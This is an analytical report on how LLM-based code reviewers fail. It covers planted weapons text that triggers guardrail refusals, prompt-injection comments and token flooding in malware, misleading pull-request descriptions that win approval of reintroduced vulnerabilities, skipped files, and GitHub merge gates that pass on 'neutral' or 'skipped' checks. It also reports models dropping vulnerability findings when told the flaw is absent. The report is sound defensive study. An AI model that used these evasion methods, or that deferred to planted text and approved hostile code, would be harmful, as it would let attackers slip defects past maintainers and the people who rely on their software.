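Attackers' files show what they hoped for, but not whether it works. In June 2026, Cohen and colleagues at JFrog tested this by giving the same file to several models. Their sample was an infected package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. It came from the same family of worms as Hades and also opened with text made to resemble forbidden weapons material. The malicious code ran as soon as anyone installed the package.

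They tried the file in chatbots, through APIs, inside Claude Code and on a model running on their own computer.

| Model | How they reached it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chatbot, API and Claude Code | The guardrail blocked the analysis every time |
| Gemini | API | The guardrail blocked the response |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Gemini identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen | Not broken down by route | All three read to the end and reported both the planted text and the hidden code |

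Cohen watched some of the answers in the blocked runs as they appeared and saw the model point out the suspicious code, and even the planted prompt, before the guardrail erased the text and replaced it with a refusal. A review program that discards partial answers after a refusal, as Anthropic advises, could therefore throw away an accurate warning about malware.

Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a guardrail stood in front of the analysis rather than on which model was smarter. The Gemini results support this, because the chatbot caught the malware while the API blocked the response. The explanation is less convincing for ChatGPT, since OpenAI runs its own safety checks. The test shows only that nothing stopped ChatGPT's answer on this file. Astra's refusal in October, on a different file, suggests that OpenAI's customers can also run into refusals.

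The test used a single sample, and Cohen gives neither the model versions nor the number of runs. The block was consistent across three ways of using Claude, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence of how often other planted text would work. Cohen warns that the results will change as providers adjust their guardrails.

### A study in which weapons text did nothing

A study from two months earlier reached nearly the opposite result for Claude. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on misleading material in JavaScript between 22 March and 5 April 2026. The study is mostly about false names that survive when the model unscrambles code, but it also covers refusals.

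The main test program was a harmless simulation that arranges linked points on a screen. Guzmán Lorenzo added text that has no effect when the program runs, including wrong comments, legal threats and instructions about weapons. In all seven tests, Opus 4.6 recognised the additions as dead code or prompt injection and continued its analysis unaffected.

Working code had more effect. Functions that performed malware-like operations led to refusals, but functions with alarming names that only did the simulation's arithmetic did not. In one case the model described the second kind as physics with edgy names.

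| What Opus 4.6 received | Route | Runs counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Readable program with weapons text | Claude Code | 0 of 1 |
| Readable malware-like functions | API | 3 of 3 |
| The same functions after obfuscation | Claude Code | 0 of 1 |
| Malware-like functions combined with misleading names | Claude Code | 0 of 1 |
| The same combination | API | 5 of 5 |
| Misleading names, no malware-like functions | API | 0 of 5 |
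| The same program, with a prompt about security | API | 5 of 5 |
| The same program, with a practical prompt | API | 1 of 5 |

Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, also refused the readable malware-like functions in three runs out of three.

The row with the security prompt is the most worrying for code reviewers, because many of them have a prompt about security, and in that row the model apparently refused a program with no malware in it. But the row is hard to interpret because Guzmán Lorenzo counted refusals with a script that searched each answer for terms such as "malware", "compromised" and "I won't". If a model answered a security question by warning that a file looks compromised, the script would count that as a refusal, though for a code reviewer it would be a finding, and perhaps the right one. A manual check of ten answers agreed with the script every time, which helps, but ten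 is a small sample for fifty conditions.

The same doubt applies to the malware-like functions. If Opus 4.6 identified them as malware and declined to help, its refusal also gave the pipeline an explanation that a person or a good parser could use. That helps an attacker much less than the guardrail refusals in JFrog's test, which erased the analysis.

The study's suggestion that obfuscation prevents a refusal is also weak. It is based on one session in which the model unscrambled the malware-like functions. The file that combined such functions with misleading names was also obfuscated, but every API run on it counted as a refusal.

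### Why the two tests disagree

Text about weapons stopped Claude in every JFrog run but had no effect on Opus 4.6 in Guzmán Lorenzo's sessions. The tests differed in several ways that could explain this, and nobody has yet varied those differences one at a time.

The access route may explain some of the disagreement between the two tests, but not all of it, because both tried weapons text in Claude Code and got different results. The route clearly mattered for Gemini. It may also have mattered for the combined file in the Opus 4.6 study, which the model analysed in Claude Code but refused through the API.

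The model or its guardrails may have changed after Guzmán Lorenzo finished on 5 April and before Cohen published on 15 June. This explanation has the most outside support. Users' complaints about Claude Code blocking security work date from April. Anthropic can adjust a guardrail without changing the model behind it, so even knowing the exact model version in JFrog's test wouldn't settle the matter.

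The files also differed. Guzmán Lorenzo put the weapons text into a harmless program, while JFrog's sample combined similar text with real malware. The two texts probably differed in wording and length too. A classifier that checks everything the model receives might allow the weapons text or the malware alone but block the two together. If so, an attacker who hides malware behind weapons text is more likely to trigger a refusal than a test with harmless code would suggest.

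The two tests may also have triggered different mechanisms. Cohen saw a guardrail outside the model cut off answers. The Opus 4.6 study found refusals by searching the model's own words, so it mostly counted cases where the model wrote that it wouldn't help or that the code was dangerous. Some text could easily trigger a guardrail without making the model refuse, and code that performs suspicious operations could make the model refuse without triggering a guardrail. If so, both results are right, and attackers can plant two kinds of refusal that need separate tests.

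Neither test covers the Claude models current in late 2026, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Their guardrails and fallbacks differ from those of the tested models, so the risk may be higher or lower for them than in the spring and summer results.

### How common and how effective

Talos has the broadest data on these techniques in real malware. Fetterman counts 84 samples from four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026, that contain text meant to influence an AI analysis. This is a small fraction of the malware in circulation, but it includes only the cases that Talos found and confirmed.

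The technique spreads mostly by copying. Over 15 months, Talos found the FRUITSHELL comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. The scripts ranged from crude to quite advanced. This copying makes it less likely that attackers choose such text because they have seen it work.

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman calls the effect inconsistent. The figure covers every kind of steering, including attempts to get a clean verdict, so it isn't a refusal rate.

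Even so, 35% would be a serious failure rate for a reviewer when an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. In practice they wouldn't be, because the same text tends to get the same response from the same guardrail. Some changes would trigger a refusal almost every time and others hardly ever.

Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect text written for a model, because it has to be in plain language. This is an advantage, since most other ways of hiding malware leave nothing so easy to search for. The fingerprinting script is a partial exception because its hidden instruction was in characters that don't display, and a search for ordinary words would have missed it until a tool converted them. A detector therefore has to check the text the model receives, which isn't always what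 appears on the screen.

### What a pull request changes

A decoy in a pull request is harder to hide from people than one in a malware sample. A colleague who reads every diff would immediately reject a login module containing a long comment about weapons. The attack makes sense mainly where people are unlikely to read the change, or where the planted text is invisible or buried in a file they scroll past. If the reviewer's filter skips that file, the decoy has no effect, but any malicious code in the file also goes unreviewed.

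Making a reviewer refuse helps an attacker if the reviewer can only object to a change, but much less if the change needs the reviewer's approval. An attacker who knows that a project's gate lets unreviewed changes through doesn't need a false approval.

Using several agents, as Cloudflare does, may not help much. Agents that run on one provider's models and read the same diff would probably all trigger the same guardrail. JFrog's results suggest that models from different providers would be less likely to fail together. However, the Gemini results show that a team has to test the API it will use rather than rely on how the chatbot behaves.

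An attacker might also target the review service rather than a single change, by sending enough suspicious pull requests to make OpenAI suspend the review bot's account. None of the cases here involved this.

If a team has turned on Anthropic's fallback, an attacker who plants text in a change might get a weaker reviewer instead of no reviewer, and so in effect choose who reviews the change.

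## What stops or shortens a review without a refusal?

A review can also fail when nothing in the change looks dangerous. The input may be too long, or the answer may stop early or be in a format the program can't read. The model may be slow or overloaded, the budget may run out, or the program may leave some files out of what it sends the model. Cloudflare has described how its internal reviewer handles most of these problems.

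### How Cloudflare's reviewer divides the work

A coordinating model launches up to seven specialists, each in its own session. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instruction file that AI coding tools read. The program writes the changes to a folder, with one patch file for each changed file, and each specialist opens the patches relevant to its subject. This costs less than pasting the diff into every prompt, because giving all seven specialists the same background text would multiply its cost by seven.

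Cloudflare's specialist models decide which files to read. A file could go unread if every model classifies it as another's subject, and Cloudflare doesn't describe a check that at least one of them opened each file.

Losing one specialist can remove most of a review's critical findings. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the code quality specialist produced 6,460 of the 7,425 critical findings that Cloudflare lists for the seven specialists, or 87%. The security specialist produced 484. If the code quality specialist fails and the coordinator writes a verdict from the other reports, the review is partial and lacks the main source of findings that block a merge.

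About 40% of the reviews that month ran in the two smaller tiers, which don't use the full set of specialists. Cloudflare uses these tiers for short changes that don't touch security-related paths. The saving is deliberate, and probably sensible for typo fixes.

### Input longer than the context window

Cloudflare's program issues a warning when the coordinator's prompt exceeds half of the estimated context window. If the prompt overflows the window, the program does not switch to another model. This rule makes sense when the only alternative is an older model with the same limit, but a model with a larger window might fit the prompt.

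An overflow in the coordinator leaves the review without a verdict, and engineers will probably notice because no review comment appears. An overflow in one specialist can produce a partial review, which engineers would notice only if the coordinator's comment mentioned the missing report.

Other products cut the input to fit a size limit. Qodex's *Limits and caveats* gives a limit of 200 KB for a diff, or about 5,000 lines at forty characters a line. The model never receives anything beyond that, so every larger change gets a partial review. Git normally lists changed files alphabetically by path, so a tool that keeps only the start of the diff, as the freeCodeCamp reviewer does, will tend to miss the same folders each time.

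Copilot used to skip pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines. This was inconvenient, but it was clear that Copilot hadn't reviewed them. GitHub removed the limit on 27 August (GitHub, 2026). Copilot now reviews very large changes, but GitHub's notice doesn't explain how much of them the model reads.

Attackers have tried to overflow a model's context window, a method known as token flooding. ESET describes an npm package whose main JavaScript file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. The attacker apparently hoped to fill the window before the model reached the script. According to Socket, the package also used prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety filters, and obfuscated code. ESET does not report that any scanner failed.

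The effect would depend on how the reviewer handles long files. If the phrase takes about five tokens, 40,000 repetitions would take 200,000 tokens, which is more than some models' context windows can hold. A reviewer that sends the whole file to one of those models would get an error and no verdict. Truncating the file could be worse, because the model might receive only padding and correctly report nothing harmful in it. A model with a large enough window would receive the script too, but the review would cost more.

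A person who opened the file would notice the padding immediately. A simple program could also detect it, since repetitive text compresses to almost nothing. Counting lines is less reliable, because one line can be any length. Cloudflare chooses its review tier by the number of lines and files, neither of which limits how many tokens a change contains.

### Answers that stop early or don't parse

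When a model reaches its output limit, Cloudflare's program retries. This works if the model writes less the second time, but it may not work for a change with many problems, because the full list could be too long on every attempt.

If a program doesn't check why the answer ended, the effect of a truncated answer depends on its format. Truncated JSON is missing its closing bracket, so it fails to parse and the review returns no verdict. A truncated plain list is still readable, so the program may post the first few findings as though they were all of them. An engineer would be unlikely to notice that the review is incomplete.

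Cloudflare logs events from its reviewer as JSONL, in which each line is a complete JSON value. If the review process runs out of memory partway through, the program reading the log can still use the lines already written, which makes the failure easier to diagnose. But that program also needs a signal that the last line has arrived, or it could mistake a partial log for a complete one.

A complete answer can also be unreadable, for instance because the model left out a required field. Cloudflare's program doesn't switch models after such an error. It applies the same rule to several other failures:

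| Error | Does the program switch models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit or overloaded model | Yes, to the previous generation | The older model may have capacity |
| Context overflow | No | The other model has the same limit |
| Rejected login details | No | Another model won't fix them |
| Job cancelled by a user or the system | No | The model isn't at fault |
| Unreadable structured output | No | None given |

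The last rule is the hardest to justify, because formatting mistakes often depend on the model and a different model might well have returned a readable answer.

### Timeouts, overload and outages

Cloudflare usually gives its specialist reviewers five minutes each, but the code quality specialist gets ten because it reads more files. The whole set has 25 minutes, and the program retries a failed session only if at least two of those minutes remain.

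A timeout in one specialist leaves a partial review, and it's hard to tell how often this happens. Cloudflare reports that 99% of reviews finished within 10 minutes 21 seconds, so very few probably reach the overall time limit. But stopping a slow specialist after five minutes shortens the whole review, so these timeouts wouldn't stand out in the total times.

Engineers at Cloudflare often cancelled review jobs that they thought had stalled, because large models can spend a long time reasoning without producing output. Cloudflare added a progress message every 30 seconds, which almost eliminated the problem.

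Two minutes after switching away from an overloaded model, Cloudflare's program sends that model one request to see whether it has recovered. The only substitute for Opus 4.7 is Opus 4.6, and the only one for Sonnet 4.6 is Sonnet 4.5, so an outage affecting all of the provider's models would leave no working substitute for either. Cloudflare's staff can then turn off the whole provider from a central setting, and running jobs send their requests elsewhere within five seconds.

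An outage may also leave gaps in the records. Cloudflare's program reports the start and end of each job to a tracking service. To keep that service from delaying a merge, the program gives up on a report after two seconds and discards some if more than 50 are waiting. If the tracking service is slow during the outage, the team may lose some of the data it needs to count failed reviews.

Anthropic's managed reviewer doesn't retry after an error or a timeout. Someone has to request a new review in a comment or, if the pull request is set up for it, push another commit. The re-run button in GitHub's list of checks doesn't start a new review. An author who is in a hurry has little reason to request one, because the failed review doesn't block the merge.

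Harness' reviewer runs one review per pull request at a time, and a new commit aborts the current review and starts another, according to the company's *Limits and quotas*. This avoids spending money on reviewing outdated code, but if commits arrive faster than reviews finish, no review completes until the commits slow down.

Copilot can also miss later commits because, by default, it reviews a pull request only once. It reviews later commits only if someone requests another review or the team has turned on reviews for every push. GitHub dismisses a formal approval from Copilot when new commits arrive, but it doesn't dismiss an advisory comment, and a colleague may assume that the comment covers the final version. Cloudflare reviewed each merge request 2.7 times on average, because engineers kept pushing fixes.

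### Spending caps and review limits

When a team reaches its spending cap, the reviewer usually returns no verdict, and someone will probably notice. Anthropic's reviewer posts one comment on the pull request saying it skipped the review. Reviews resume when the next billing period starts or an administrator raises the cap. Anthropic puts the average cost at $15 to $25 per review, so a monthly cap of $5,000 would pay for roughly 200 to 330 reviews.

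Who pays for reviews determines who stops getting them when a limit is reached. By default, GitHub charges an automatic Copilot review to the author of the pull request, so one developer can reach their limit while colleagues still get reviews. If the organisation pays, reaching its limit stops reviews for everyone whose usage it covers.

CodeRabbit's *Review rate limits* describes a review allowance for each developer that refills over time. If someone takes over a developer's account and opens hundreds of pull requests, an individual allowance limits the damage, whereas under a shared cap those requests could use up everyone's reviews. According to CodeRabbit's *On Demand reviews*, a team can stop reviews beyond its plan, approve each one, or let them continue at extra cost.

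Billing rules can also exclude a whole class of authors. Until August 2026, Copilot couldn't automatically review most pull requests opened by bots, because there was no licensed account to charge. Pull requests from GitHub's own coding agent got a more limited review. A team that had turned on automatic reviews could easily have assumed they covered its bots' code. GitHub can now charge the organisation for both kinds of review if an administrator has enabled the policy that allows it.

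### Files the model never sees

Cloudflare's filter mostly removes long, repetitive files, such as lock files and compressed code. Including them would make reviews cost more and lead the model to comment on things nobody will fix. Other tools can check some of these files better. For example, a dependency scanner can compare the versions in a lock file with a list of known vulnerabilities.

It makes sense for the filter to exempt database migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure, for example by adding or deleting a column. A mistake in one can destroy data, which is much harder to reverse than an ordinary code change.

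The exemption fixes one case, but the filter still relies on markers in the file to identify generated code. Cloudflare counts a comment that turns off a JavaScript style checker as one of these markers. Developers also put that comment in files they write by hand, so the filter may skip ordinary code by accident. An author can also add a marker deliberately. Any filter that relies on something the author controls, such as a file's name, folder or opening lines, can leave changed code unread.

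Copilot's exclusions mostly depend on file and folder names. GitHub's list includes everything in folders named vendor, generated, dist, out or bin, with exceptions for Rust files and some SAP code in bin. These folders usually contain copied or machine-generated files, but a developer can also put original code there.

The list also includes files that run code. A Gradle build file is a program that runs whenever someone builds the project, and the configuration files for Jest and Next.js, two common JavaScript tools, can contain ordinary JavaScript. GitHub also excludes package.json, which can list commands that run when someone installs the package. The npm malware that JFrog tested also ran on installation. Code in these files can run on developers' laptops and build servers, where attackers often look for passwords and access keys, even if it never reaches the finished product.

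Bito, another review vendor, skips even more files by default. Bito's *Excluding files, folders, or branches with filters* lists all files ending in .yml, .json, .xml, .properties or .md. Many projects define their automated tests and releases in .yml files, including the job that runs the LLM code reviewer. With these defaults, the reviewer wouldn't read a change to a .yml file that disabled that job. The list doesn't include .yaml, another common ending for the same kind of file, so Bito might review a change in a .yaml file that it would skip in a .yml file.

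CodeRabbit skips files whose names seem to contain the eight-character code that build tools often add to their output. It warns that this filter can also match a hand-written file, though such accidents are rarer. Teams can make bigger mistakes with their own rules. If a team excludes all JSON files and tries to keep package.json by adding it to the list of included files, CodeRabbit reviews nothing, because the list limits the review to package.json and the exclusion removes it.

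Some filters read their settings from the repository, where a pull request may be able to change them. *Support ignoring generated files* (mbg, 2025) added an experimental option to CodeQL, GitHub's rule-based code analyser, to skip files that the repository's own settings mark as generated. Copilot's reviews also use CodeQL. Anthropic's reviewer takes instructions from REVIEW.md, which can list paths where it should report nothing. Because these are instructions rather than a filter, the model may still read the files, but the pull request's author would see no findings for them either way.

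Administrators can also use GitHub's content exclusion settings to stop Copilot from reading certain files, but an ordinary author can't add a file to the exclusion list by renaming it.

Octopus, another review product, partly solves the problem by running one check before its filter. The team keeps its list of files to skip in the repository, but Octopus first searches the complete diff for build output and dependency folders, such as dist and vendor, and blocks the pull request until someone removes them. An author can't avoid this check by editing the list. However, the check doesn't cover other skipped files. One of Octopus's example lists skips database migrations, which is the opposite of Cloudflare's choice, and includes a note to review them by hand, which works only if someone remembers.

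ESET expects attackers to look for similar gaps in malware scanners. It suggests that scanners might truncate or only partly parse unusual or badly structured files, and that attackers might use custom file types that only their own tools can process. It gives no examples of either in a real attack.

Whether anyone notices a skipped file depends on what the product reports. CodeRabbit's summary lists the files skipped by its default rules. A user in the GitHub forum thread *Github Copilot code review doesn't review most files* quotes a notice that Copilot had reviewed 5 of 15 changed files and made no comments. An attentive reader would see that ten files had not been reviewed, but someone looking only for problems might take the notice as good news.

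### Cloudflare's lean toward approval

Partial reviews are riskier when the reviewer leans toward approval, as Cloudflare's does. A specialist reviewer that times out contributes no findings, which makes approval more likely unless the coordinator accounts for the missing report.

A developer can also clear some findings by replying to them. If the developer says they won't fix a problem, or just acknowledges it, Cloudflare's reviewer treats the finding as resolved and raises it again only if the problem gets materially worse. If the developer disagrees, the coordinator reads the explanation and either accepts it or argues back. This prevents endless disputes with a bot, but it gives a developer who submits a bad change some influence over the next verdict. Cloudflare mentions no exception for critical findings.

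A human reviewer can force an approval by posting a set phrase as a comment. The program checks for the phrase before the review starts, so the override works even if the model provider is down or the LLM reviewer has a bug. The program also logs each use.

Cloudflare is proudest that engineers used the override on only 0.6% of merge requests. This suggests the reviewer rarely held up urgent work. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a reviewer that approves most changes gives engineers little reason to override it. The figure also doesn't separate engineers who disagreed with a finding from those who couldn't get a review during an outage.

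## How often does misleading text make a completed review approve bad code?

The calling program can detect a refusal or a timeout if someone has written code to look for it. But a false approval arrives in the correct format, so no error handler runs, and the log entry looks the same as one for a sound change. The team may not learn of the mistake until the defect causes trouble.

Misleading text is only one cause of false approvals, because models also overlook defects that nobody has tried to disguise. To measure the effect of the text, a researcher has to show a model the same bad code with and without it.

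### Defects that reviewers miss without an attacker

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known defects in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them. It then tested eight reviewers built on four models, including GPT-5.2, on these pull requests, along with Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. The projects had merged all of these pull requests, so any people who reviewed them had missed the defects too.

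*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models with human reviewers on 350 pull requests. Given only the diff, the models found 15–31% of the issues that people had flagged. All eight did worse when the prompt also included surrounding code.

Newer models still approve many faulty changes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in November on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. The study labeled 55 of the patches wrong, though all of them passed the benchmark's usual tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings and could run code before deciding. Of the 495 reviews of wrong patches, 290 (59%) ended in approval. The approval rate ranged from 45% for Opus at high effort to 78% for Haiku at low effort.

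That 59% is probably too high an estimate for serious defects. Shen and colleagues used a model to classify whether the original bug report required the behaviour that each patch got wrong. The behaviour was classified as required for only 6 of the 55 patches and as not required for 32, so some of the approvals may have been reasonable. The patches were also unusually hard to judge, because the researchers excluded any that failed the usual tests.

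### Misleading comments in short samples

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. Most were 15 to 60 lines long. Thornton then varied only the comments. Five of the eight variants were no comments, accurate comments, neutral comments, mildly misleading comments, and adversarial comments written to persuade a reviewer that the code was safe. The other three used more elaborate adversarial comments, and Thornton tried them on only 30 samples.

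Five commercial models reviewed all the variants. Three open-weight models reviewed only the bare code and the main adversarial version.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found in bare code | Found with adversarial comments |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
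| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and three of the eight models found slightly more vulnerabilities with the adversarial comments. With the comments, Gemini missed four vulnerabilities that it had found in the bare code and found four that it had missed there, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. A test of this size would probably have detected a ten-point drop but could easily miss a drop of two or three points. The elaborate comments worked no better than the simpler ones.

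The scoring may hide part of the effect. Thornton counted a vulnerability as found if the answer contained a keyword for it. Adversarial comments can contain the same keywords, so a model that only repeated the comment could be credited with finding the vulnerability. Bare code has no comments to repeat, so this error wouldn't cancel out between variants, although Thornton argues that scoring errors do because the same rules apply to every variant. The problem is probably small, since Thornton checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments and found only one that repeated the comment in this way.

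Some vulnerabilities were hard to find regardless of the comments in the code. Four of the five commercial models missed a login check whose running time leaks secret information. Three missed a race condition, in which something can change between a permission check and the action it permits. Three also missed a set of Java access rules that are each correct but unsafe in combination. A reviewer has to work out how the program behaves over time or how several parts interact to find any of these.

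Thornton also tried some remedies. Telling the models not to trust comments reduced the number of new misses caused by adversarial comments across the commercial models from 14 with the standard instructions to four. Adding warnings from a rule-based code analyser raised average detection from 92.5% to 96.9%, but Thornton had checked beforehand that such tools could detect every sample. The gain would probably be smaller on real code, where they miss more.

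Removing the comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, and Thornton advises against it. But DeepSeek Chat also scored 89% on bare code, and its four-point rise with adversarial comments could have been chance, so this is weak evidence that removing comments does harm.

### Malicious scripts and very large files

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. In March 2026, the company's threat team found a script on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running customers' code, with thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI tools. The team then inserted similar comments into 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and made 18,400 calls asking seven unnamed models to classify them.

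As few as 20 comments cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Very large numbers of comments often made models more likely to label scripts malicious. With 1,000 comments, a second cheaper model labelled 91% of the scripts malicious, and the detection rate of one of the stronger models rose from 67% to 76%. A third cheaper model detected fewer scripts than at baseline, at every number of comments tested.

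Cloudflare concludes that the share of comments in a file matters more than their number. Average detection was 67.3% without added comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter.

File size could explain much of this pattern, because the same 20 comments make up a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one. With or without added comments, the models detected nearly every script under 500 KB but only 12–18% of those over 3 MB. To separate the effect of comment share from that of file size, Cloudflare would have to compare files of similar size with different shares of comments.

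The models may have missed malicious code in some large files because they saw only part of the file. Cloudflare's team shortened 47 scripts, the largest of them 2.8 MB, to fit the models' limits. Cloudflare says the models also overlooked malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines of harmless library code surrounded it. A team can act on the finding about large files without knowing how well misleading comments work, because it can measure a file's size before the review starts.

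The experiment included no harmless scripts, so the 99% doesn't show that models can distinguish good code from bad. They may flag any file full of comments about its own safety. One model was 14 percentage points more likely to flag a script when the comments were in Russian, which could mean more false alarms for honest programmers who comment in Russian.

With 1,000 or more comments, two of the stronger models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. So the same kind of text can make one model approve bad code and another return no verdict.

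### Misleading pull request descriptions

A comment usually describes nearby code, so the model can check the comment against it. A pull request description can also refer to things outside the repository, such as a decision the model cannot look up.

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) measured how much misleading pull request descriptions affect reviewers in *SEVRA-BENCH*. They reversed 150 real security fixes, each of which put a known vulnerability back, and submitted each reversal under 15 kinds of misleading description. Eight models reviewed the pull requests one at a time, with tools for searching the code and reading other files. The reviewers' instructions didn't mention security.

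Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected more than about 70% of the pull requests under every kind of description. The weaker models rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective kinds. Descriptions generally misled models most when they made claims the model couldn't check, while models often caught claims that the diff contradicted.

GLM-5 provides the clearest evidence that the text changed the verdict. Melo and colleagues found that, of the changes it approved under the description that fooled it most, it had rejected over 80% under other descriptions. GLM-5 could evidently detect the problems in most of these changes, but accepted an explanation for them.

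Opus 4.7 described the submission as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews, and no other model did so in more than 10%. This warning helps a maintainer, who might otherwise treat the rejected change as an honest mistake and invite the author to try again.

These results overstate how often an ordinary hostile pull request would succeed. Melo and colleagues started with 2,250 pull requests and kept the 1,062 that at least one of two cheap models had approved. If a strong reviewer would have rejected all the discarded pull requests, a 30% approval rate on those kept would be about 14% of the original set. The two cheap models were also among the eight in the final test, so their scores are low partly because the test included only pull requests that at least one of them had already approved.

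### Why the results differ

Stronger models usually resist misleading text better, but how much better depends on where the text appears. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 247 vulnerable files, first with neutral instructions and then with instructions asserting that the vulnerability was absent. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%. This test is harsher than Thornton's because a claim in a model's instructions warrants more trust than a comment in the code.

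Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that a high detection rate can be poor evidence that a model recognizes vulnerabilities. With neutral instructions, Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of the repaired files too. In a sample the researchers checked, 57.5% of Opus 4.5's warnings about repaired files concerned other real bugs, but 75% of the 240 warnings from all six models were false alarms. When Opus 4.5 flagged a vulnerable file, it identified the actual vulnerability only 54% of the time. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, so the commercial models may have scored around 90% partly because they flag almost anything. Pereira and colleagues required a comment about the specific defect and found much lower detection rates.

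Attacks are also easier to detect in short samples than in whole projects. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) planted 208 working attacks in copies of ten real projects. Six combinations of reviewer and model detected 50–60% of the attacks when they reviewed each pull request separately, but only 16–22% when they reviewed many pull requests together. Splitting an attack across several pull requests changed detection by at most five percentage points, while combining an attack with genuine work under a plausible description reduced detection by 10 to 18 points. Giving a reviewer a long history to help it catch slow attacks could therefore reduce detection.

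The number of attempts also matters. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions based on SEVRA-BENCH on 159 known vulnerabilities, without selecting for changes that had fooled other models. The reviewers could run code. With up to five unrelated descriptions per vulnerability, at least one succeeded for 4.4% of the vulnerabilities against Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.3% against GPT-5.5. Attackers did much better when they used the reviewer's feedback. Revising the code this way raised the rates to 20.8% and 15.7%. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, attackers who used feedback to repeatedly rewrite the accompanying text got 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities approved.

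Fixed misleading text rarely fools a strong current reviewer into approving an ordinary hostile change, but an attacker who can keep trying is a serious threat. The rates for weaker models are less certain because SEVRA-BENCH tested those models on changes chosen to be hard.

In 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that hostile code can also lead reviewers with tool access to run commands on their host machine.

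### False approvals compared with missing verdicts

A missing verdict is easier to notice than a false approval, and often easier to fix. In Shen and colleagues' test, 32 reviews failed because the account had reached its spending limit, and the researchers noticed and reran them. They also repeated 20 completed Opus reviews, 11 of them of wrong patches, and no verdict changed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that rerunning the same reviewer will correct few false approvals.

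Missing verdicts also seem fairly rare in these tests. Shen and colleagues got 15 unreadable verdicts in 810 reviews (1.9%), all from Sonnet and Haiku. In Thornton's test, 417 of 8,766 calls (4.8%) to the commercial models failed, mainly because Perplexity's service was unstable.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the 59% rate at which Claude models approved wrong patches, because any change can end up without a verdict but only a wrong one can be falsely approved. The comparison depends on how many of a team's changes are wrong. Shen and colleagues cite a share of 16.7% for agent-written Django patches that had passed the usual tests. At that share, about 10% of all reviews would approve a wrong patch, roughly five times the rate of unreadable verdicts, though not all of those patches would have a serious defect. If only 3% of changes were wrong, the two failures would be about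 equally common. A team that works on security code might see more missing verdicts than these tests suggest, since its changes are more likely to trigger a guardrail.

A single false approval usually does more harm than a single missing verdict. If a sound change gets no verdict, the team loses some time and pays for another review, which cost about 12 cents on average for Opus at high effort in Shen's test. A false approval can put a serious defect into the project, and it may also lead a colleague to read the change less carefully. The difference is smaller if the merge gate fails open, because a bad change can then reach the project without a verdict too.

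## What happens to the merge when the reviewer gives no verdict?

A review that ends without a verdict usually still leaves a result on the pull request, such as a failed check, a neutral check or a comment. Whether the change can merge depends on how the merge gate treats that result. On GitHub, several of the results a broken review can leave count as a pass.

### How GitHub turns a result into permission

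When a program finishes checking a commit, it reports one of the eight conclusions listed in GitHub's *Status checks*. A team can make a check required by adding its name to the rules for a protected branch, usually the main one. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, three of the eight conclusions satisfy that requirement.

| Conclusion | Meaning | Satisfies a required check? |
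|---|---|---|
| success | The check passed | Yes |
| neutral | The check finished without passing or failing the change | Yes |
| skipped | The check didn't run | Yes |
| failure | The check failed | No |
| timed_out | The check ran out of time | No |
| action_required | Someone has to act before the check can pass | No |
| cancelled | The run stopped before it finished | No |
| stale | The check took so long that GitHub gave up on it | No |
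| No conclusion yet | The check is waiting or still running | No, the merge waits |

The "neutral" conclusion is useful for tools that only give advice, such as a spelling checker. But the program running a check sets the check's conclusion. GitHub has a "timed_out" conclusion that would block the merge, but a reviewer whose model call times out can report "neutral" instead, and the change can go through.

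Some tools report their result as a commit status, which is simpler and has no neutral value. These tools have to mark a broken review as a success or a failure, or leave it pending.

A required check has to pass on the latest commit, so a passing result from yesterday doesn't cover code the author pushed today. The result may not come from the reviewer, because anyone with write access to a repository can set the state of any check in it, by hand or with a script. A team can guard against this by requiring that the result come from a particular GitHub app.

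### A crashed review that lets the change through

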